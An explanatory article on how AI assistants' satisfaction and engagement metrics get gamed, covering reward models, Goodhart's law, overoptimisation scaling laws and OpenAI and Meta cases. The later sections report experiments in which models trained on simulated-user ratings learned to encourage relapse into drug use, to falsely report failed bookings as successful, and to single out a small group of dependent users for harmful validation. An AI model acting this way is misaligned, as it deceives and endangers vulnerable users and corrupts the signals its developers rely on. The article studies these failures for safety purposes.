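# Gaming of satisfaction, engagement and wellbeing metrics used to train AI assistants

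## Which scores shape an AI assistant, and who controls them?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Meta AI, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Its core is a language model, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers a company repeatedly adjusts to improve the output. To do this, the company needs a way to measure improvement. It can check the answer to an arithmetic problem or a piece of computer code, but it usually can't check advice on a family quarrel. For such advice it uses a proxy, a quantity it can measure in place of the one it cares about, such as how many people pressed the thumbs-up button, how many came back the next day, or how a panel of doctors scored the reply.

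Gaming a score means raising it, intentionally or not, without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. This is close to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose accuracy once it becomes a target. Where gaming can occur depends on how companies build and release assistants.

### From raw text to release

The first stage is pretraining, in which the company trains the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information but is bad at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows a pretrained model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model's output begins with George W. Bush, then drifts to internet gambling rules and plant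 breeders' rights.

In supervised fine-tuning, engineers continue training the model to predict text, now using a smaller set of questions with good answers, and the model learns to respond to questions by answering them. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model writes answers to a prompt and a scoring system rates them. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

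OpenAI described its own version of these stages in May 2025, after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the questions behind its reward signals, the scores that guide reinforcement learning: whether an answer is correct, whether it is helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape the model's behaviour.

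OpenAI then tests the candidate model. Offline evaluations run it on stored prompts in mathematics, coding and general chat, with no users involved. Experienced staff talk to it in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users while others keep the old one. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups larger than chance would explain must come from the model. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. If the results look good, it releases the model to everyone. The cycle repeats often. GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had five major updates in its first year.

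### How a reward model learns from choices

Reinforcement learning consumes far more ratings than people could supply by hand, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Its usual training data are pairs. A person reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a number, *r*, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the two numbers into a predicted probability:

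$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the prediction is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 2 points gives 88%.

During training, the reward model receives a penalty for each pair, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If it gave A a 73% probability, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The training procedure adjusts the model to make the average penalty over all the pairs as low as possible.

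The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a high score does not by itself mean a good answer. The data have the same limit, since the preferred answer in a pair need not be correct and both may be wrong, as Lambert points out. The formula also leaves out the reason for a choice. If people tend to pick longer answers, the reward model learns to favour length. If they tend to pick answers that agree with them, it learns to favour sycophancy, which is agreement, praise or validation that the facts do not justify. Lambert lists both among the known biases of preference data.

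A reward model can also learn from single clicks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta trained on a million replies from its Meta AI chatbot. Each reply had one label, which recorded whether the user had left a heart on it. The model estimates the chance that a new reply will get a heart.

### What the scores observe

Satisfaction metrics count expressed approval, such as hearts, thumbs-up ratings and choices between two answers on the screen. They capture reactions in the moment, and few people react. Users left hearts on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. Han and colleagues found these hearts concentrated in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, often as a friendly way to end a conversation. Such a score leaves out everyone who doesn't react, and it misses cases where a user discovers a week later that the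 advice was wrong. People also seldom applaud a refusal, even when it is the right response, and Meta's heart-predicting model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores. In its first statement on the withdrawn update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Engagement metrics are calculated from logs of what users did, without asking them anything. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta trains the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, gives formulas for two such metrics. Engagement breadth is the share of periods in a test week in which a user was active, averaged over all users. If the periods are days, someone active on three of the seven contributes 0.43. Engagement depth is the total engagement over the week, averaged only over people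 who engaged at all. The formula doesn't specify whether the total counts messages, minutes or something else.

Because depth counts only active users, it can rise when people stop using the product. Suppose two users each send 50 messages a week and eight each send 5. Depth, measured as weekly messages per active user, is 14. If the eight light users leave, depth rises to 50 although nobody is using the product more. Breadth would fall in the same week, which is a good reason to report the two together.

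Other engagement signals are simpler. Meta has recorded whether a user writes again within ten minutes, and whether a new user is still active in the second week. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it says shows that the product is "useful enough to come back to". That may be why some people return, but others return out of habit or loneliness, and their visits look the same in the log.

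Wellbeing metrics are meant to show whether using an assistant leaves people better off. One way to build them is to survey users. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or voice, and reported on their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and any problematic use. The researchers warned that self-reports may not match what people really feel, and that changes in wellbeing may take longer than a month to appear.

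Another way is to grade conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses when a user shows signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Automated graders and clinicians then marked the model's replies. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. These grades are valuable, but they cover only the assistant's words and don't measure what happened to the user afterwards. A later outcome, such as whether someone who asked for help with insomnia now sleeps, would measure benefit more directly, but it is much harder to collect because it happens away from the product.

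### Where a score takes effect

A score shapes an assistant most directly when it is used as a reward in training, and developers normally combine several. Han and colleagues fixed the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, with both scores learned from trained annotators' judgements. They then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights were hard to balance because predicted hearts and safety tended to conflict. User approval still shapes new models. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that GPT‑5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on problems that standard tests do not always reveal.

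A score can also determine which examples the model learns from. For its characters, Meta took prompts from real conversations, generated several candidate replies to each, and scored them with a reward model. The best candidate went into the next round of fine-tuning if it cleared a set threshold. In this method, called rejection sampling, the model trains on the selected replies but gets no reward at this step. Nie and colleagues tried five user signals and kept two for selecting data this way: the predicted chance that the user continues the conversation and the predicted chance of a thumbs-up.

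Companies also use scores to choose between finished versions of an assistant. Meta typically gave the new version of its characters to 10% of traffic and the old version to another 10%, and compared them over a week. It expressed the result as a percentage lift, so a rise in average active days from 2.0 to 2.1 is a lift of 5%. A reward model can predict some of these results before a release. Han and colleagues used theirs to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the later changes in hearts from users. They proposed using it, alongside other checks, to stop releases that would lower the rate of hearts. Choosing versions this way makes a score a training target even if no reward signal contains it, because a company that builds twenty versions and keeps the one people click on most has optimised for clicks.

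Finally, companies publish scores. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) opens by stating that more than 900 million people a week use ChatGPT "to improve their daily lives". This is an engagement count, not evidence that those lives improved, and it would be the same if half of those people were worse off. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record daily and weekly user numbers as a sign of growth, and user counts are the right evidence for that.

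### Gaming by the model and gaming by the controller

Sometimes a score rises because the model has learned a trick. OpenAI found a harmless case in 2026 when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. Use of the word had jumped 175% after the launch of GPT‑5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. An optional personality called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. One of the reward signals used to train it had scored answers with creature words higher than similar answers without them, as Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* explains, and later training spread the habit to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT‑5.5's training had already begun by then.

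OpenAI did not intend to train its model to talk about goblins, but training reinforced whatever raised the score. Meta's researchers had a similar problem when they trained a model to earn heart reactions from users. When they optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which is consistent with the finding that users often leave a heart when they say goodbye.

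The other route is through the metric's controller, the party that defines the metric, collects its data and decides how to use and publish the result. For AI assistants, one company usually does all of this. It can raise a score without changing the model, by altering how the metric is defined, which users or conversations are sampled, or how its components are weighted.

Figures that OpenAI published in October 2025 illustrate how much a reported improvement can depend on the measure chosen. They concern one update and how it handled conversations in which users show signs of psychosis, mania or similar emergencies. The company estimated that responses falling short of its guidelines had dropped by 65% in recent live traffic, compared with the model of two months before. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT‑4o on difficult cases found 39% fewer undesired responses. On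 an automated test of deliberately hard conversations, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%. All three numbers may be right, since they rest on different conversations, graders and points of comparison. OpenAI's headline figure, a reduction of 65% to 80% across several areas, matched the estimates from live traffic, and the company published the other results on the same page. It cautioned that small differences in measurement can change the results for such rare events and that future figures may not be comparable. Nothing in this disclosure points to manipulation, but a less scrupulous company could have published only the 89% figure.

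Developers exercise discretion even earlier, when they choose what to count. Han and colleagues considered hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and chose hearts as their satisfaction metric partly because hearts had the strongest link to engagement, measured by whether users came back. A rise of ten percentage points in the rate at which a new user gave hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. They disclosed the choice and their reasons, but the numbers are redacted in the chart comparing predicted and actual rates of hearts.

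Outsiders can rarely check these choices. Public platforms exist, notably Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. But Lambert notes that leading laboratories keep many of their internal evaluations private, and that as of 2026 there is little public literature on how companies adjust a model's personality to raise engagement.

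## Why does a satisfaction score become less accurate once it is a target?

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the chosen measures often did worst. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart offered a law for such cases: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The paper is now easiest to find as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. Goodhart later called the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, in an account that a central-banking blog reposted as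 *Goodhart's law* (2018).

Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real relationships that depend on the conditions under which the data was collected. People probably do rate good advice above bad advice when nobody is writing the advice to win ratings, but training an assistant on ratings changes that condition.

The wording that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, since a measure can lose some accuracy and still be useful.

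The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim about social indicators such as crime rates and test scores. He argued that the more people rely on an indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (reproduced in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). One of his cases was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers, so the teaching got worse and the scores became less accurate. The economists Bruno Frey and Jana Gallus have applied similar reasoning to national happiness statistics.

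### Four ways for ratings and benefit to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. The mildest is regressional Goodhart. A rating reflects the quality of an answer plus other things, such as the user's mood or a slip of the thumb. If a company tests twenty versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the highest approval, it has probably picked a version that is both fairly good and lucky, so approval will tend to drop when the company measures again. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this affects every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, treats it as the easiest form to deal with, because a statistician who knows how noisy the ratings are can discount the high ones. The two views are compatible because discounting gives a realistic estimate of the winner's quality but doesn't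 recover a better version that lost through bad luck.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces cases unlike those used to learn how the measure relates to the goal. Suppose raters have seen answers of 50 to 300 words and preferred the longer ones, which usually explained more. A reward model trained on their choices may give its top score to an answer of 3,000 words. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions that its optimised models sometimes wrote very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

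Checking the score on ordinary output may not reveal the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model chooses among three answers. It gives two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a strange one 2% of the time, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The reward is weighted 60% on acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature that is strong in the strange answer. On ordinary output the reward looks sound, because it ranks the 0.9 answer above the 0.6 answer and the strange one rarely appears. But the strange answer has the highest reward, so strong enough optimisation makes the model give it almost every time, and average acceptability falls from 0.74 towards 0.4.

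In causal Goodhart, a score is correlated with a benefit, but raising the score directly doesn't produce the benefit. For example, Meta's model trained on heart reactions added farewells to its replies. Users had presumably enjoyed the chats they ended with a heart, but adding a goodbye doesn't make a chat more enjoyable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. An apology may well accompany a good correction, but adding one doesn't make an answer more correct.

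Adversarial Goodhart needs another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the (possibly legendary) story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. With user ratings, the other party could be a support team whose bonus depends on the ratings, so it asks for them only after easy conversations. Business of Government (2019) warns that if managers track progress by customer surveys, employees will come to think the strategy is to maximise survey scores. The party that sets the target can also be at fault, and Goodhart later noted that authorities often have an incentive to show that they have met their own targets. The model itself may also be the other party, as in experiments where models learned to manipulate simulated users for approval.

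### Substance and flattery

A small calculation shows how a rating can change its meaning while users go on rating exactly as before. Let an answer's rating *R* be the sum of its substance *B* and its flattery *F*. Both vary from answer to answer, independently and with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero, so a negative *F* means an answer blunter than average. Substance helps the user, and flattery does half as much harm as an equal amount of substance does good. The true benefit is then

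$$U = B - 0.5F$$

Someone who sees only a rating of 4 has to guess how much of it is substance. The best guess is a fixed fraction *k* of the rating, chosen so that the error, *B* − *kR*, is uncorrelated with *R*. Since *F* is independent of *B*, the covariance of *B* with *R* is just the variance of *B*, which gives

$$k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(B,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(B)}{\mathrm{Var}(B)+\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

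For normal distributions, uncorrelated variables are also independent, so the error averages zero at every rating. The expected rating divides between two components, one of which is flattery, in proportion to how much each varies.

If substance and flattery both have a variance of 1, a rating of 4 splits equally between them. The expected value of each is 2, and expected benefit is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = +1.0. If the variance of flattery rises to 9 and nothing else changes, substance accounts for one tenth of the rating, or 0.4, and flattery for the other 3.6. Expected benefit falls to 0.4 − 0.5 × 3.6 = −1.4.

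| Variance of flattery | Expected substance at rating 4 | Expected flattery at rating 4 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 3.6 | −1.4 |

In every row, users give one point for each unit of substance and one for each unit of flattery. Only the amount of flattery has grown. A rating of 4 is a good sign at first, but it becomes a bad sign once flattery varies more than twice as much as substance.

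Suppose a company keeps the top 1% of answers by rating. With the original supply of flattery, those answers average a rating of 3.8 and a benefit of +0.9. With the larger supply, they average a rating of 8.4 and a benefit of −3.0. On the company's dashboard, the higher rating would look like progress.

The expected benefit turns negative because flattery raises the rating and also hurts the user. If flattery were harmless, so that *U* equalled *B*, it would only add noise to the rating, and the expected benefit of the answer rated 4 would be low but still positive, at +0.4. The example widens the spread of flattery, whereas real training might raise its average level, but the result is similar. If both variances stay at 1 and every answer gains 3 units of flattery, the expected benefit at a rating of 4 is −1.25.

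### Optimising a learned score

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this kind of decline in language models. They used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now very old, but later work still starts from their curves.

Checking whether a reward model's score still matches what people prefer is expensive, because it requires fresh human judgements at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which they called the gold model. It compared pairs of answers to produce 100,000 artificial preferences. They used these to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised an assistant against a proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer without new human judgements, they could track both scores as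 they optimised the assistant further.

They applied pressure in two ways: reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the answer the proxy scores highest is selected. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method had moved the assistant from its starting point. It is zero when the new assistant gives every answer the same probability as the old one did, and it grows as the two differ more. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

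The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the early gain and β the loss that overtakes it. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score on the best-of-*n* curve peaks at 1.0 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a worse answer, with a gold score of only 0.66. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, where it held.

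Larger reward models and more preference data both gave better gold scores and less decline, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Making the assistant larger did not make the overoptimisation worse. A penalty for moving away from the original model, which is a common safeguard, did not help much. In these runs it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart. They attribute the gold score's eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because under their assumptions simple noise would slow the score's rise without reversing it.

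Gao and colleagues acknowledge an important limit of the experiment. The gold model stands in for the people who give the ratings, so its score doesn't measure whether their choices serve them well. In terms of the flattery example, the experiment measures how a prediction of *R* drifts away from *R*, but not the additional gap between *R* and *U*. A flattering answer that the gold model scored highly would have counted as a success.

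### What later work added and corrected

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on pairs of answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the problem remains. They used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, and the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results. Correcting for answer length in the training objective did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

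Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of preference data without finding a clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Whichever quantity is smaller sets the limit. Once *K* passes roughly log *M*, further pressure has no more information to work with and risks overoptimisation. They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log *M* fitted the peak gains closely, explaining 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy, although plain log *M* did almost as well there. Returns on data are meagre under this rule: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises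 the square-root term by only 40%. The preferences again came from a model, and Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences as future work.

Mathematical work shows that a goal can keep improving even as its measure becomes less accurate under selection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies what happens to a goal as selection on an imperfect measure becomes extreme. In the benign case, the goal and the measure's error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error. The measure then becomes less and less useful for distinguishing among the highest-scoring candidates, but the goal keeps rising. In another case, extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal and tend to occur with low values of it, so pushing up the measure drives the goal to its minimum. Earlier analyses assumed that the error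 was independent of the goal, which is doubtful for flattery, since an assistant may have most reason to flatter when it has little of substance to offer.

### When is it safe to optimise a rating?

How closely a rating must follow benefit depends on how selective the company is and how often large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) derives rough limits. Suppose the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, which would be remarkably high for a satisfaction survey. If the errors are normally distributed, a company can select down to about the top 12% before the measure stops being much use for ranking those that remain. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, it should stop at about the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely with such errors would require a correlation of 0.99995.

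Weak selection is therefore itself a protection. The better of two answers is usually the kind the model was already giving, which raters have seen many times, but choosing the best of 10,000 turns up unusual answers. *Embedded Agency* makes the same point about extremal Goodhart, a problem that affects heavily optimised outputs but not typical ones. It is hard to know when to stop optimising, because the proxy score does not show when actual quality has started to fall.

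That sign has to come from fresh measurement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises checking a trained model against human judgements kept out of its training and testing it on prompts designed to break it. Developers can also collect new ratings on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. By Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a training run into *k* such rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. They derived this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites later experiments by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

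But new ratings correct only the reward model's estimate of what users like, and if users like flattery, the ratings will accurately reflect that. In the example above, a developer could collect a million new ratings and learn again that *R* = *B* + *F*. Measuring the benefit itself, even for a hundred answers, would be far more informative, because the correlation between rating and benefit falls from +0.32 to −0.61 as the supply of flattery grows. A sample that small would normally be enough to detect such a large change.

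### The case for keeping ratings

User ratings are still worth collecting. They are quick and cheap to gather, and a thumbs-down can point to a failure that nobody thought to test for. Without ratings, a company would have to rely on its own staff and on tests written in advance, and both miss problems that millions of users run into.

There has been a similar argument about targets in English hospitals and doctors' surgeries. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, discusses a target meant to give patients quicker access to a family doctor. In one survey, 30% of patients said their practice wouldn't let them book three or more working days ahead. Many critics saw such effects as a reason to scrap targets and star ratings altogether. The article also quotes a more modest view, that health indicators are "tin openers rather than dials",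 meaning that they prompt an investigation but don't settle it.

This suits satisfaction scores well, and developers need to read the conversations behind low scores as much as those behind high ones. In the example with abundant flattery, an answer rated −4 has an expected benefit of +1.4, because its low rating mostly reflects a lack of flattery. Training the model to avoid such answers would remove some of its best advice. By reading the conversations, a developer could tell a wrong drug dose from a correct but unwelcome diagnosis.

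## Can a model learn to win approval by manipulating users?

Some people welcome validation that others would find useless, so a model that can tell them apart may earn more approval by flattering only those who reward it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated users. The models learned to target the users who rewarded bad advice, even when they made up only 2% of all users. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that training on ratings can produce this behavior, but not how often it does.

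### Earlier evidence that raters reward agreement

Researchers already knew that language models tend to confirm what users believe. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause by labelling the answers in preference data for features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, then calculating which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors. People also sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a mistake, even when the alternative was correct.

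Ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy, since models also learn from agreeable writing in pretraining. Williams and colleagues consider it unclear how much comes from reinforcement learning. Their experiments avoid this problem by starting with a model that behaves well and observing how it changes as it trains on feedback.

### The simulated users

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with some safety training and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Another copy of the model simulated the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. In one setting its ratings were too unrealistic, so GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, replaced it.

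In a 2024 preprint, Williams and colleagues call a user "gameable" if a chatbot can win positive feedback from them by harmful means. They created such users through instructions to the rating model. In conversations about overspending, for example, they told it that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", while other users wanted the chatbot to tell them not to. The researchers wrote the bad preferences themselves, so the open question was whether a safety-trained model would discover and exploit them.

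They used four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations written by another language model.

| Setting | Situation | What raised the ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user struggles with one of 12 problems, such as drinking, theft or violence | Support for the harmful urge | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | To report a successful booking, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
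| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it, enjoying it and rating later replies higher | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A user hints at liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the assistant held a batch of conversations and the rating model scored them. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make replies with a good label more likely and replies with a bad label less likely. KTO suits thumbs ratings because, unlike the Bradley–Terry method, it can learn from ratings of single replies rather than choices between two. The next round started from the updated model. Training continued until the average rating stopped rising, and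 the researchers examined the version with the highest rating, which a company would probably pick.

### What the assistant learned

At first the assistant mostly behaved well, with some lapses in action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In therapy talk, the trained assistant urged a chef who had survived an overdose to take heroin before a critic's visit. It also helped a pharmacist with a gambling addiction plan how to steal and sell medication. In action advice, it reassured a transplant patient that skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine would probably make little difference.

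When helping with bookings, the assistant told a couple that it had reserved a table for their anniversary even though the reservation system was down. Its instructions forbade it to give ticket details after an error, but they also included a note that users couldn't see errors and would only know about one if the assistant mentioned it. This note probably made the deception easier for the assistant to discover than it would be in a product without one.

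Results were similar with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, and with a simpler training method that used only the best conversations. The habits also spread to other tasks. An assistant trained only on action advice began to claim false successes in booking assistance. Its reward on that task was 0.93, compared with 0.35 for the untrained model, on a scale where the best-scoring model gets 1.

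### How 2% of users became a target

Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users, who reward harmful encouragement, with others who preferred sound advice, because it is unlikely that everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward encouragement to relapse. Each conversation began with notes about the user, similar to the memory that some chatbots keep between chats. The notes described gameable users as dependent on the chatbot and easily convinced, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice.

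In one comparison, a restaurant owner admits to shouting at his staff and his wife. His message is the same in both cases, but the notes describe him differently. If they describe him as open to feedback, the assistant praises his honesty and asks what is causing his anger. If they say he believes the chatbot's advice is infallible, the assistant blames his staff and family and tells him to assert his dominance.

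The model can learn this behaviour without planning to. Its replies vary at random, so some are slightly more indulgent than others. Dependent users rate the indulgent replies up, and independent users rate them down. Training adjusts the probability of a reply given everything that comes before it, including the notes, so indulgence becomes more likely after notes about dependence and less likely after notes about independence. In the next round, dependent users receive indulgent replies more often. A few of these replies are more indulgent than any before, and the users' ratings reinforce the most indulgent ones.

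A hypothetical example shows why targeting earns higher ratings. Suppose gameable users rate validation 9 and honest advice 4, while everyone else rates validation 3 and honest advice 8.

| The assistant's behaviour | Rating from gameable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Validates everyone | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |
| Validates only gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

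Validating everyone would sharply lower the average reward, so training would quickly remove the habit. Validating only the gameable users adds 0.02 × 5, or 0.10 points, to the average without lowering rewards from other users. The measured rewards follow a similar pattern. On a scale where the best model for each group scores 1, an assistant trained entirely on gameable users earned 1.00 from them but only 0.20 from the others. Training on the 2% mixture raised an assistant's score from 0.50 to 0.75 with gameable users and from 0.95 to 1.00 with the rest.

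Even an average gain of 0.10 can drive training, because KTO trains on individual conversations, and selecting those with the highest and lowest ratings can give a small group of users a large weight. Suppose a developer ranks 1,600 conversations together, 32 of them with gameable users, and labels the 100 lowest-rated thumbs-down. If honest advice to gameable users gets the lowest ratings of all, those 32 conversations make up 32% of the thumbs-down examples, although they are only 2% of the pool.

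In a blog post of the same title, the researchers argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. They compare this to how a model can learn about Paris without Paris filling 5% of its training text. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect many examples from a very small minority of them.

### How clear does the signal have to be?

Notes describing a user as easily convinced are an unusually clear signal, so Williams and colleagues also tested less obvious ones. When gameable users differed from the others only in liking red rather than blue, the assistant learned to target them faster than it had with the explicit notes. The researchers suspect that words suggesting gullibility had made the safety-trained model more careful.

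They also removed the notes. When the opening messages differed only subtly, the assistant struggled to separate the two groups after one message but did better after two. In another version the openings were identical, so only the user's next message could show which group they were in. In both versions, about 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users. An assistant that is less certain which users are gameable therefore also harms some users who never rewarded harmful behavior.

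These follow-up tests used a population that was half gameable, which makes targeting much easier. With the invented ratings above, validation gains 5 points if the user is gameable and loses 5 if not, so it raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. A signal might appear in 90% of gameable users and 10% of others. In a population of 10,000 split evenly, 5,000 people would show it, and 4,500 of them (90%) would be gameable. If only 2% of the population were gameable, 180 gameable users and 980 others would show it. Only 16% of the people showing it would then be gameable, so validating them would lower the ratings. If only 1% of other users showed the signal, validation would raise the ratings, because 180 of the 278 people showing it (65%) would be gameable.

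The experiments indicate that a model can learn to target 2% of users when clear notes identify them, and half of all users from faint signs. They leave open whether a model could pick out a 2% minority from faint signs.

### Why averages and standard tests miss it

If the assistant gives harmful advice to every gameable user and to nobody else, the overall rate of harm is 2%. Someone who reads 100 random conversations will find two harmful cases on average, and has a 13% chance of finding none. The average rating doesn't reveal the harm either, because it rises in the example. Even an accurate measure of benefit can mislead if a company reports only the mean. If 98% of users gain 0.2 points of wellbeing and 2% lose 5 points, the mean rises by 0.096 points.

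Standard tests have another weakness, because their questions usually contain no information about who is asking. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on three public tests, two of them from Sharma and colleagues. One of those two measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The other measures how much its feedback on a poem, argument or solution changes when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The third test counts how often the model completes a sentence with toxic language. Lower scores are better on all three.

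| Therapy-talk model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
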